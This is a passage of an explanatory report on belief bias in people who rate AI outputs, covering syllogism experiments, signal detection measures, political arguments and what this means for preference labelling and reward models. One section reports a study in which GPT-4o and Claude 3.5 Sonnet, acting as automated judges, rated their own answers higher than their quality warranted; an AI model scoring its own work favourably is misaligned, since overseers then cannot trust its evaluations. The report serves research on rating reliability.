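# How reliably people judge the logic of AI outputs when they already hold a view, and what reduces the error

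## What raters of AI outputs are asked to judge

Companies that build AI systems, and researchers who study them, ask people to judge the systems' outputs. These raters may be crowd workers, study participants or specialists in the subject of the question. They score answers, choose the better of two, or mark where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, and developers use the results to train new models and evaluate existing ones. In many rating tasks, raters must judge whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. People tend to judge this by whether they already accept the conclusion. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias and have studied it for decades, using arguments far simpler than a typical AI answer.

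### Validity, soundness and strength

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises (the reasons offered for it) are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Truth is a property of single statements, so an invalid argument can have a true conclusion.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether whales are mammals or fish. Here are four short answers it might give.

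| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every animal with mammary glands is a mammal. Whales have mammary glands. So whales are mammals. | Every animal that lives in the sea is a fish. Whales live in the sea. So whales are fish. (Conflict item) |
| Invalid | Every mammal breathes air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. (Conflict item) | Every fish has a heart. Whales have hearts. So whales are fish. |

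The mammary-gland argument is sound. The sea argument is valid but unsound because its first premise is false. In the breathing argument, all three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Crocodiles also breathe air, so the same reasoning would classify them as mammals. The heart argument has the same faulty form, but its conclusion is absurd, so the fault is easy to see.

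A conflict item is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid argument with a believable one. The sea argument and the breathing argument are the conflict items here. A rater who never reads the premises, and just approves of "whales are mammals" and disapproves of "whales are fish", would mark the mammary-gland and heart arguments correctly but get both conflict items wrong. This rater would get full marks on a test without conflict items. An ordinary batch of AI answers may be close to such a test if most of the answers are right and most of the reasoning is passable.

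Laboratory materials use the same design. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two invalid arguments with the same structure, one ending in "some addictive things are not cigarettes" and the other in "some cigarettes are not addictive". People often accept the first, whose conclusion is believable, and usually reject the second.

Of the two conflict items, the breathing argument is better evidence. A valid argument with a false conclusion must contain a false premise, so a rater who rejects the sea argument may be correctly judging its soundness rather than its validity. Experimenters address this by telling participants to assume that the premises are true. The breathing argument doesn't have this problem, because its only flaw is its logic.

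Most AI answers do not aim at validity. For example, "Three large trials found that this drug lowers blood pressure, so it will probably lower yours" gives good reasons for its conclusion but does not guarantee it. Argument strength is how well the reasons support the conclusion. No mechanical test determines it, and raters can legitimately use their background knowledge to judge it. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) accept that relying on prior belief is often sensible, but consider it harmful when the task is to assess the form of an argument. Belief bias is therefore easiest to identify in judgments of validity, because for judgments of strength a critic first has to show how much weight the prior belief deserved.

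### Belief bias and its neighbours

Several other biases can produce the same wrong rating, and the remedies may differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

People can show belief bias even when they have no stake in the conclusion. Trippas and colleagues give this example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, but many people call it valid even though hardly anyone cares about the outcome. Experimenters test for belief bias by keeping an argument's logical form fixed, varying how believable its conclusion is, and checking whether acceptance changes.

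Motivated reasoning requires a stake in the conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define it as people being more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. Hahn and Harris (2014), in a review of research on bias, describe a motivational bias as in a sense the person's goal, whereas a cognitive bias is an unwanted by-product in someone who is otherwise trying to be accurate.

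Myside bias is the habit of judging evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own position. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) attribute it to convictions, which involve values and emotional commitment, and attribute belief bias to beliefs that can be checked. Anyone can check the claim that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but the claim that Americans spend too much on health care is closer to a conviction. Stanovich and Toplak also report that people who score high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking show less belief bias but no less myside bias.

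Myside bias is a pattern in people's judgments, and *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* makes explicit that motivated reasoning is one possible cause of it. A more charitable explanation is that some people have good earlier evidence against a claim, which gives them some reason to distrust a new argument for it. To an observer, this looks just like wishful thinking. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that most myside thinking is irrational.

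*The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses an experiment designed to separate the influence of existing beliefs from the influence of wanting a particular answer. A participant first answers a factual question with a number, chosen so that the truth seems equally likely to lie above or below it. The participant then reads a message that the truth is above the number, or one that it is below, and judges whether the message is true or false news. Both messages are equally plausible to the participant, so someone with no preference should trust them equally, even if they give too much weight to existing beliefs. If participants trust the politically welcome message more, the likely reason is that they want it to be true.

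Confirmation bias is the broadest of these terms. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a study of people checking AI answers, use it for a general tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief or hypothesis and to undervalue information that conflicts with it. It covers searching for evidence as well as weighing it, so it can affect what a rater chooses to look up, even before they see an argument. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, found that reliable measures of it in individuals were still lacking. He also found that scores on different biases correlate only weakly, so a rater's resistance to one bias is poor evidence of resistance to another.

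Automation bias concerns the source of a text. Recchia and colleagues describe it as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Researchers can test for it by showing raters the same text labelled as the work of either an AI system or a person. If raters accept the text more often under the AI label, whatever its conclusion, they are deferring to the machine. In practice the biases overlap, because a rater who knows that a system is usually right already holds a belief about its next answer and can then look for confirmation of it.

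### Where human judgments enter AI development

In the most familiar task, preference labeling, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices and then train the AI system to score well with the reward model, so patterns in the labels can carry over into the system. Raters are usually asked about overall quality and left to decide how much logic should count. A rater who prefers the breathing argument to the sea argument has arguably done the job properly, because the user wanted to know what whales are, but the label does not show whether the rater noticed the bad inference.

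Raters who label single steps make a more exact judgment, marking each step of a solution as right or wrong. Conflict items occur naturally in this task whenever a faulty step reaches the correct figure, and raters who already know the final answer will find the fault harder to catch.

People also score outputs in evaluations and check automated judges, which are language models prompted to grade other models' outputs. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes one such arrangement at Amazon Web Services. Three trained raters from an in-house team scored each of 5,364 answers from nine language models of the time on six qualities, and the nine models scored the answers with the same rubric. The team slipped damaged answers into the work, for instance with the words of each sentence in reverse order, and removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice.

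The team then compared the models' scores with the human scores and showed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the quality warranted. When human ratings are scarce, the team suggests using a small sample of them to correct a large number of model ratings, or, if there are none, using a panel of judges from different model families. This is one team's practice and does not establish how the whole industry divides the work. Recchia and colleagues give a reason for such arrangements, which is that human feedback may become unreliable or too expensive as AI systems take on harder problems. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge, often with help from a model, can still supervise a stronger system.

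Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats human ratings as unbiased, but these ratings can be biased. If human raters accept bad arguments for true conclusions, an automated judge with the same weakness will closely match their ratings and look accurate.

The rubric separates logic from truth. Raters judge on a five-point scale whether the arguments in the output follow logically from one another, and a separate question covers whether the output is a correct and accurate response. The logic item is loosely worded, though. Its short definition refers to reasoning that "follows a clear flow", which can also describe an invalid argument. The prompt for the model judges lists "soundness of reasoning (given the premises)", which is closer to validity, and includes an instruction to leave factual correctness aside.

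### Measuring a rater's logic

The percentage of correct answers combines how well a rater tells valid arguments from invalid ones with how readily the rater calls any argument valid. Signal detection theory measures these separately, using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of valid arguments that the rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of invalid arguments that the rater accepts.

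The theory assumes that each argument leaves the rater with an impression of how well it holds up. These impressions vary from argument to argument along a bell curve, one curve for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, and the rater says "valid" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe the rater:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and 0 means the rater cannot tell valid from invalid at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a rater who accepts readily and positive for one who is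 reluctant to accept. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains that the criterion can change with the demands of the task or with personal preference while sensitivity stays the same.

Subtracting F from H can mislead. A rater with H = 0.69 and F = 0.31 has a difference of 0.38, a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. A more lenient rater with H = 0.98 and F = 0.84 looks much worse, with a difference of only 0.14, but d′ is still about 1. The difference is smaller because c is lower, at about −1.5.

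The formula for d′ assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Trippas and colleagues tested this assumption on 22 studies with 993 participants and found no systematic departure from it when the analysis allowed for differences between participants and between items.

To expose belief bias, the analyst has to work out the rates separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Consider again the rater who ignores the premises, now with equal numbers of arguments from all four cells of the table. Over the whole set H and F are both 0.50, so d′ is 0 and c is 0 as well, which looks like coin-flipping without any leaning. Split by believability, the same answers show a rater who accepts every believable argument and rejects every unbelievable one. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so analysts adjust such rates slightly before they apply the formulas.)

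### Agreement is not accuracy

Rating teams often cannot compute H and F because nobody has established which outputs are valid, so they report how far raters agree. But three raters who all judge the balanced set of arguments by whether the conclusion is believable will agree on every item and get half of them wrong. Statistics that correct for chance agreement do not reveal this error, because the raters agree for a systematic reason.

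The figures in *Play Favorites* show that agreement between raters is hard to interpret even without a shared bias. All three raters gave the same score to 87% of answers on the logic question, but Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.14. The gap arises largely because nearly all the answers got high marks. Three people who each said "yes" at random to 95% of answers would all agree about 86% of the time.

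The study also reports 95% accuracy on the logic question, measured against a sample of 210 answers rated by a more expert team. A score counted as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of three expert scores. This measures agreement with better-trained people, so it would not reveal the effect of a belief that both teams hold. The rank correlation between the two teams' average scores on this question was only 0.23.

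Hahn and Harris describe a similar problem in psychology. Early researchers studying how people perceive others had group members judge one another, and treated agreement among them as the measure of accuracy. Methodological critiques in the 1950s largely ended this work, and researchers turned to experiments whose materials supply the standard, so that a difference in response reveals the error. A rating team can do the same by mixing in arguments already known to be valid or invalid, including enough conflict items to identify raters who read only the conclusion.

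## Laboratory experiments with formal arguments

Psychologists have mostly studied belief bias with syllogisms, which are arguments that relate three categories through two premises and a conclusion. Experimenters can use logic to determine whether a syllogism is valid, so they know the right answer to every item. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) reported three experiments in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, and most later studies have copied their design.

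### The Plymouth experiments

The participants were 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most read passages of about 80 words written like current affairs articles, on topics such as smoking, wealth and police dogs. The police dog passage included the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The experimenter then asked whether a particular conclusion followed.

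It follows from the premises that some police dogs are not highly trained, because the vicious ones can't be, but people find this hard to believe. They readily believe that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, but this does not follow. The premises would still be true if every highly trained dog were a police dog and some other police dogs were vicious. Both conclusions are therefore conflict items, on which logic and belief disagree. Swapping "police dogs" and "highly trained dogs" in the premises, but not in the conclusions, makes logic and belief agree.

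The instructions told participants to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. These are the percentages who answered "yes".

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
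| All 120 people | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

The bottom row weights each experiment by its number of participants. Its overall figures match those in *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997). Participants judged about 89% of items correctly when logic and belief agreed, but about 42% when they conflicted, which is worse than guessing. In the first experiment, both kinds of conflict item used the same premises, and twice as many people accepted the believable conclusion that didn't follow as accepted the unbelievable one that did.

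The second and third experiments tested more mundane explanations for belief bias. The bias was about as large when participants saw the bare premises without a passage, and when they did not have to explain their answers. Changing the order of the terms made no real difference either. The instructions in the third experiment also put more stress on logical necessity and repeated this point at the end, but participants still answered "yes" to the invalid, believable items two thirds of the time.

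### What the rates imply about sensitivity

In the combined Plymouth results, H is 0.89 and F is 0.71 for believable conclusions:

d′ = z(0.89) − z(0.71) = 1.227 − 0.553 ≈ 0.67

c = −½(1.227 + 0.553) ≈ −0.89

For unbelievable conclusions, H is 0.56 and F is 0.10:

d′ = z(0.56) − z(0.10) = 0.151 + 1.282 ≈ 1.43

c = −½(0.151 − 1.282) ≈ 0.57

On these figures, a believable conclusion makes people much more willing to say "valid", since the criterion differs by almost one and a half standard deviations. It also seems to make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, because sensitivity is less than half what it is for unbelievable conclusions. H minus F shows the same pattern, at 18 percentage points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones.

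For almost three decades, most researchers accepted the second effect and built theories to explain it. The difference between the two effects matters for rating AI outputs because they need different remedies. If a rater's threshold for accepting agreeable conclusions is too low, their impression of the argument is still usable, and they may only need to be stricter. But a rater who can't tell good arguments from bad ones when the conclusion is agreeable needs some other way to find the fault.

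### Poorer discrimination or a lower threshold

Whether the second effect is real depends on how hits and false alarms change together as a rater becomes more lenient. Researchers study this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot, which has F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. A rater using one threshold gives one point. If the rater becomes more lenient but discriminates just as well, the point moves up and to the right along a line. A point on a higher line reflects better discrimination.

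The dispute is over the shape of that line. An analyst who subtracts F from H assumes the line is straight and rises at 45 degrees. Signal detection theory predicts a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The curve is symmetrical if impressions of valid and invalid arguments vary by the same amount, as the formula for d′ requires, and lopsided if they don't.

The Plymouth averages give two points, (0.10, 0.56) for unbelievable conclusions and (0.71, 0.89) for believable ones. They fall on different straight lines, and also on different symmetrical curves, because the d′ values differ. But one lopsided curve passes through both:

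z(H) ≈ 0.90 + 0.59 × z(F)

This curve describes a rater whose impressions of valid arguments vary about 1.7 times as widely as their impressions of invalid ones. If it is right, people told valid arguments from invalid ones equally well in both conditions, and belief only changed their threshold for calling an argument valid. Two points are not enough to determine which model is correct.

Confidence ratings give more points. Participants rate each argument from 1 (very sure it is invalid) to 6 (very sure it is valid). Counting only the 6s as acceptances gives the point for a very strict threshold. Counting 5s and 6s gives the point for a looser threshold, and continuing down to a rating of 2 gives five points in all.

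As Trippas and colleagues recount, Klauer, Musch and Naumer criticised the subtraction method in 2000, using a wider range of experimental designs, but their results were still consistent with belief affecting discrimination. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings and found curved plots, with the believable and unbelievable points lying on a single curve. They concluded that belief bias is purely a change in people's readiness to say "valid". If they were right, the theories had been explaining an effect that didn't exist. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the plots are straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of this research, and that the model from 2000 fits the older data well.

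Dube and colleagues had also found lopsided curves, which would make d′ misleading. Trippas and colleagues suspected that the lopsidedness came from pooling unlike cases. If a rater has a d′ of 3 for easy arguments and 1 for hard ones, with all the bell curves equally wide, an analyst who pools the two sets will wrongly estimate that impressions of valid arguments vary 1.32 times as widely as impressions of invalid ones. Pooling raters can also distort sensitivity. If two raters both have a d′ of 1, but one is strict, with rates of 0.31 and 0.07, and the other is lenient, with rates of 0.84 and 0.50, their averaged rates give a d′ of only 0.76.

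Trippas and colleagues analysed 22 studies and found that the lopsidedness largely disappeared once they allowed for such differences, so d′ is usable. Across those studies, the believability of a conclusion did not generally change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, which partly supports Dube and colleagues. The Plymouth averages pool 120 people who each judged only one or two problems of each type, so some of the gap between 0.67 and 1.43 may come from the pooling.

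Some experiments still find that belief affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2014 commentary, describes a 2013 experiment by Trippas and others. Believability consistently changed how readily participants accepted conclusions, and it also changed accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and with unlimited time. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes experiments in which participants saw two syllogisms and picked the valid one, which was meant to remove the effect of a general readiness to say "valid". Belief bias disappeared when both syllogisms were fully visible, but when participants could see only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions.

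It is well established that people accept believable conclusions more readily. Whether they also become worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones depends on the person and the task. Saying that people apply a lower threshold to believable conclusions goes slightly beyond the data. Trippas and colleagues point out that a believable conclusion might instead make every argument for it feel stronger, whether valid or invalid. In the usual design, both would produce exactly the same answers. The difference could matter in practice, because a rater who is told to be stricter may not notice that an argument feels stronger than it should.

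### Proposed mechanisms

The simplest explanation, selective scrutiny, is that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they don't. Evans and colleagues proposed it and then found reasons to doubt it. If it were right, the participants they recorded thinking aloud should have gone back to the premises much more often after an unbelievable conclusion. But the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell only slightly, from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones. Quayle and Ball add that the theory can't explain why logic affects whether people accept believable conclusions. In the Plymouth data, people accepted 89% of believable conclusions when they were valid and 71% when they were invalid.

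Another explanation is that people misunderstand logical necessity. The premises about dogs leave open whether some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, and a participant may feel entitled to settle the question by what is plausible. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compared this explanation with selective scrutiny. According to Quayle and Ball, the misunderstanding account correctly predicts that the extra effect of belief on invalid arguments disappears when the premises contradict the conclusion. However, it does not explain why belief also affects valid arguments, where the premises guarantee the conclusion.

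According to the theory of mental models, a reader first imagines one situation that fits the premises, such as a group of calm, highly trained dogs and a separate group of vicious police dogs. In that situation, the conclusion that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs is true. A reader who finds the conclusion believable accepts it without looking further, but one who finds it unbelievable looks for another situation that fits the premises and makes the conclusion false. In this example, such a situation exists, because all the highly trained dogs could belong to the police. If a conclusion is valid, no such situation exists, and the reader should accept it.

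Quayle and Ball asked participants how sure they were of each answer and found that confidence was higher for valid arguments, whether or not the conclusion was believable. This counts against both selective scrutiny and the standard mental-models account, because if people stopped reasoning as soon as a believable conclusion fit, they would be equally confident about valid and invalid arguments for believable conclusions. Quayle and Ball suggest that invalid arguments are harder to hold in working memory, because the reader has to construct more than one situation, and that people rely on belief when this becomes too difficult. They also found that belief bias was mainly a tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions rather than to accept believable ones.

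Many current theories divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slower, deliberate ones. In the traditional version, people quickly reach an answer based on belief and can override it with logic only through deliberate effort. The recordings from Plymouth fit this only in part. Some participants talked through the premises before reaching a conclusion, as a careful reasoner would. They still gave the answer that fit their beliefs on 30% of the valid, unbelievable items and 54% of the invalid, believable ones, compared with 70% and 73% for participants who mentioned only the conclusion. Working from the premises may not have been the reason for the lower error rates, since people who have understood an argument find it easier to talk about its premises.

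*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses measurements of how long people look at the parts of a problem to argue that they process belief and logic in parallel. On this account, people notice that the two disagree and then need time to resolve the conflict. Consistent with this, Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate on problems where belief and logic conflicted.

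Some researchers go further and propose that people have logical intuitions, meaning they sense validity quickly and without effort. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) describe the main evidence in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*. When experimenters ask people to ignore logic and judge only how believable a conclusion is, people still rate "the cancer is cured" as more believable when it follows from the premises than when it contradicts them.

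People may instead be responding to repeated words, without assessing the logic at all. In the valid version, the premises are "if the tumor disappears then the cancer is cured" and "the tumor disappears", and the conclusion repeats words from the first premise. In the invalid version, the first premise refers to the cancer progressing, so the conclusion does not match it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need invalid arguments that differ in matching. One reverses the first argument: "If the tumor disappears, then the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. Therefore, the tumor disappeared." Its parts all match, but it is invalid because the cancer might have been cured without the tumor disappearing. A second invalid argument has a first premise about a tumor that grows, so the conclusion no longer matches. People with logical intuitions should treat the two invalid arguments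 alike, whereas people who rely on matching should prefer the matching one. Ghasemi and colleagues report that participants in their earlier study preferred the matching argument, and their 2025 experiments test whether training in logic changes this.

This evidence weakens the case for logical intuitions, but people may still sometimes sense whether an argument is valid. Matching would be a risky way to rate AI outputs, because an answer can reuse the wording of its premises throughout and still be invalid.

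### Who shows the effect less

Belief bias also affects people who reason well. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier findings in which people of high cognitive ability, given unlimited time, judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. People of low ability were equally accurate with both but readier to accept the believable ones. Able reasoners may apply their skill mainly to conclusions they disagree with, which would fit selective scrutiny even if that account fails for people in general.

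In other work that Ding and colleagues describe, participants who gave few logically correct answers responded quickly. Those who gave the most were relatively unbiased but took longer, especially over invalid arguments with believable conclusions. This does not prove that slowing people down would help, since the slower participants may differ in other ways.

The largest difference in these studies is between age groups. Ding and colleagues gave 24 syllogisms to 45 people aged 60 to 78 and 48 people aged 18 to 25. They replaced the category shared by the two premises with the letter A so participants couldn't judge the premises by what they already knew.

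| | Older adults | Young adults | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and belief agree | 96% correct | 87% correct | 0.20 |
| Logic and belief conflict | 22% correct | 83% correct | 0.73 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that the age difference accounts for, leaving aside variation that other effects explain. The older group's scores are close to those of a rater who judges by the conclusion alone. On conflict items, the effect size falls from 0.73 to 0.29 after controlling for education, so education explains part of the gap. The paper swaps the labels on its printed examples of the two kinds of conflict item. This is probably a misprint, but if the scoring had followed those labels, the result for conflict items would be reversed.

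The same study measured working memory and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Need for cognition statistically accounted for some of the age difference on both kinds of item, while working memory did so only on conflict items. The result for need for cognition fits Stanovich and Toplak's finding that open-minded thinkers show less belief bias, but neither result shows that changing someone's attitude to thinking would change their answers.

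The young adults in this study got 83% of conflict items right, compared with about 42% for the Plymouth students. The studies are not directly comparable, because the young adults had first answered two practice problems correctly and were given different materials. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat any one figure as the normal size of belief bias.

A rating team might use such tests to choose raters, but a single item would not be enough. In the third Plymouth experiment, each participant judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to the first barely predicted their answer to the second. Of the 16 people who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. Berthet reports that tests with several belief bias items give reasonably consistent scores, with a Cronbach's α (a measure of how well the items agree) above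 0.70. He also reports that performance on bias tasks in general is only moderately correlated with cognitive ability, so an intelligence test would be a poor substitute.

### From syllogisms to long AI answers

The Plymouth participants had an easier task than most raters of AI outputs. They knew the question was about logic, could assume the premises were true, and had only one inference to check. They still did badly when the logic conflicted with their beliefs. A rater asked to judge overall quality has less reason to look at the logic, so there is little ground for expecting belief to influence them less.

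Suppose the Plymouth rates did carry over to AI outputs. A rater sees 100 answers with believable conclusions, of which 80 are well reasoned and 20 contain an invalid inference. The rater rejects 29% of the faulty answers, or about 6, and 11% of the good ones, or about 9. The rater therefore accepts about 14 of the 20 faulty answers, and most of the rejected answers are well reasoned. The rates could be worse in a real batch. Half the arguments in the experiments were invalid, and a rater who expects nearly every answer to be sound may accept answers even more readily.

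But the experiments can't establish how often people misjudge the logic of AI outputs, partly because difficulty varies enormously with the form of the argument, even when belief has no influence. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024), which examines whether language models show similar effects, quotes pooled results from six studies of people. Accuracy was about 45% when a valid conclusion existed and 41% when none did, but it was 1% for one form and 90% for another. A long AI answer can also combine many forms of argument, with unstated premises and calculations in between. The rater has to find the faulty step before judging it, and syllogism experiments don't measure that skill.

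Evaluating most AI answers also requires judging how strong an argument is, and prior belief can be legitimate evidence for that. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue that the contrast between logic and belief is unnecessary in theories that extend logic to degrees of probability. Someone who doubts an argument because its conclusion is improbable may be reasoning well about the premises. Unlike the Plymouth participants, a rater checking a chatbot's medical advice can't simply assume that the premises are true.

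The forced-choice experiments are the closest in format to preference labelling because participants compared two arguments directly. Belief bias disappeared in these experiments only when both arguments were in full view, but a rater can rarely take in two long answers at once. The two answers in a preference task may also reach different conclusions, and a rater may then prefer the one whose conclusion they more readily accept, even if its reasoning is worse.

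## Experiments with political and everyday arguments

A rater comparing two AI answers about abortion or gun control may care a great deal about what each one concludes. Experiments with political arguments come closer to that rater's position than experiments with conclusions few people care about, such as "some highly trained dogs are not police dogs." Political arguments also introduce myside bias, because people on opposite sides find opposite conclusions believable.

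Researchers have long suspected that a stake in the conclusion distorts judgment. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which committed partisans rated the same scientific evidence as more valid when it supported their own views. In 2006, Taber and Lodge reported that prior beliefs had a similar influence on how people judged political arguments. But when two sides rate the same evidence differently, that alone doesn't show which side is wrong, if either is. Syllogisms avoid this problem because each one has a correct answer.

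### Political syllogisms

Gampa and colleagues ran three studies. The first used 924 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers take psychological surveys: 490 liberals, 110 moderates and 324 conservatives. Each participant judged 16 arguments, half of them valid. Eight of the 16 had conclusions that suit liberals, such as "Abortion is not murder", and the other eight had conclusions that suit conservatives, such as "Tax increases harm the economy". This is the four-cell design again, except that which conclusions count as believable depends on the participant's politics. Gampa and colleagues call the valid arguments "sound", but they tested judgments of validity, because they told participants to assume the premises and answer "yes" only if the conclusion could be derived from them.

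Participants answered correctly 73% of the time. They placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and the paper reports how answers changed with each step along it. The size of the coefficients suggests that they are changes in probability, which would give these rough figures.

| Argument | Change in acceptance per step towards "very conservative" | Change across the whole scale |
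|---|---|---|
| Valid, conservative conclusion | +1 point | +6 points |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | +6 points | +36 points |
| Valid, liberal conclusion | −6 points | −36 points |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | −2 points | −12 points |

Each side was too lenient with arguments for its own conclusions and too strict with arguments for the other side's. On average across the two kinds of conclusion, politics changed acceptance by about the same amount for valid arguments (3.5 points a step) as for invalid ones (4 points). This looks more like a shift in the criterion than a loss of sensitivity, and the paper's regression also showed no sign that the effect depended on validity.

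The second study recruited 1,489 people from Project Implicit, another research website, and used more conversational language for the arguments. In one argument, Judge Wilson believes that people may kill any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, so she concludes that nobody may kill a fetus. This is invalid because her rule covers only living things that are not persons, so it doesn't imply that killing a person is forbidden.

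Participants first practised on four easy arguments with immediate feedback, then judged four political ones. They got only 53% right, where guessing would give 50%, and did much better on valid arguments than on invalid ones. This may be partly because people often hear "if" as "only if", which would make Judge Wilson's argument valid. Participants' political views still affected their judgements. On a rating scale from −3 to 3, each step towards the conservative end raised ratings of arguments with conservative conclusions by 0.06 and lowered ratings of those with liberal conclusions by 0.07, or about 0.4 of a point each across the whole scale. All the participants had the practice session, so the study shows that the bias remained after practice but not whether practice helped.

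The third study repeated the task with a nationally representative sample of 552 liberals and 557 conservatives, who got 56% right. Here the effect was clear only for conservative conclusions, where ratings rose by 0.08 per step, or about half a point across the scale. For liberal conclusions, the difference was too small to be reliable. Gampa and colleagues describe their effects as modest but persistent. *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (Dolan, 2022) reports a later syllogism study with the same general conclusion.

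These results don't show which side is more biased, as Gampa and colleagues say. In the third study, liberals' agreement with liberal and conservative conclusions differed by only 0.39 points on average, while conservatives' agreement differed by 1.48, so conservatives had a larger difference in belief that could bias their judgments. The two groups did equally well on arguments without political content.

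### Reasons that support a claim without proving it

Everyday political arguments usually consist of a claim and a reason rather than a syllogism, and the reader has to decide whether the reason supports the claim. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, tested students on this with one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and whether television violence causes real violence.

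They use "soundness" to mean that the reason is relevant to the claim and supports it, which is looser than the sense used so far. One of their flawed arguments is that television violence causes real violence because children who watch violent shows often comment on them while watching. The reason is plausible but irrelevant to whether anyone becomes violent. An acceptable one is that spanking works because methodologically sound studies have shown that it reduces aggression. The students' instructions were to mark an argument acceptable if the reason supported the claim and flawed if it didn't.

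Wolfe and Kurby had measured the students' beliefs on a nine-point scale in an earlier online survey. For the first experiment they invited only people who clearly believed or clearly disbelieved both claims. Each student judged 40 arguments on the two topics, half for the claim and half against it, with acceptable and flawed reasons equally common on each side. The students also judged 20 arguments on other subjects, to check that believers and disbelievers reasoned equally well in general.

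The first experiment had 40 students, the second 118 and the third 173. In all three, students set a lower criterion for arguments whose claim they believed. In the third, this effect accounted for 18% of the variation in the criterion for arguments about spanking and 12% for those about television violence, excluding variation explained by other factors. Sensitivity didn't differ between believed and disbelieved claims in any of the experiments, which agrees with the general finding of Trippas and colleagues for syllogisms.

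The second experiment added students with no strong view. They were no better than the others at telling good reasons from bad ones, although they should have been if conviction impairs reasoning. Screening out every rater with an opinion might therefore remove a bias in one direction without making the team any better at spotting bad reasons.

Wolfe and Kurby suggest that students scrutinise a claim less when they believe it. If so, the extra scrutiny they give to claims they don't believe makes them reject more arguments, both good and bad, without making them more accurate. However, Wolfe and Kurby didn't measure how students processed the arguments, and one-sentence arguments on two topics are limited evidence.

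### Comparing belief with argument quality

These experiments show that belief matters. A group at University College London has directly compared its effect with that of argument quality, using paragraphs like those people see on social media.

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, report three experiments in which participants said how far they believed political claims such as "Abortion should be legal" and rated the quality of one argument about each. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, explains that the good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while the bad ones relied on circular reasoning or on appeals to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih adds that a separate group of 49 people had compared the good and bad arguments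 side by side beforehand, to check that the good ones came across as better.

Participants in the first experiment rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but agreeing with the conclusion affected ratings roughly three times as much. People who have just stated their beliefs may think they are supposed to use them when rating arguments, so half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. This made no apparent difference.

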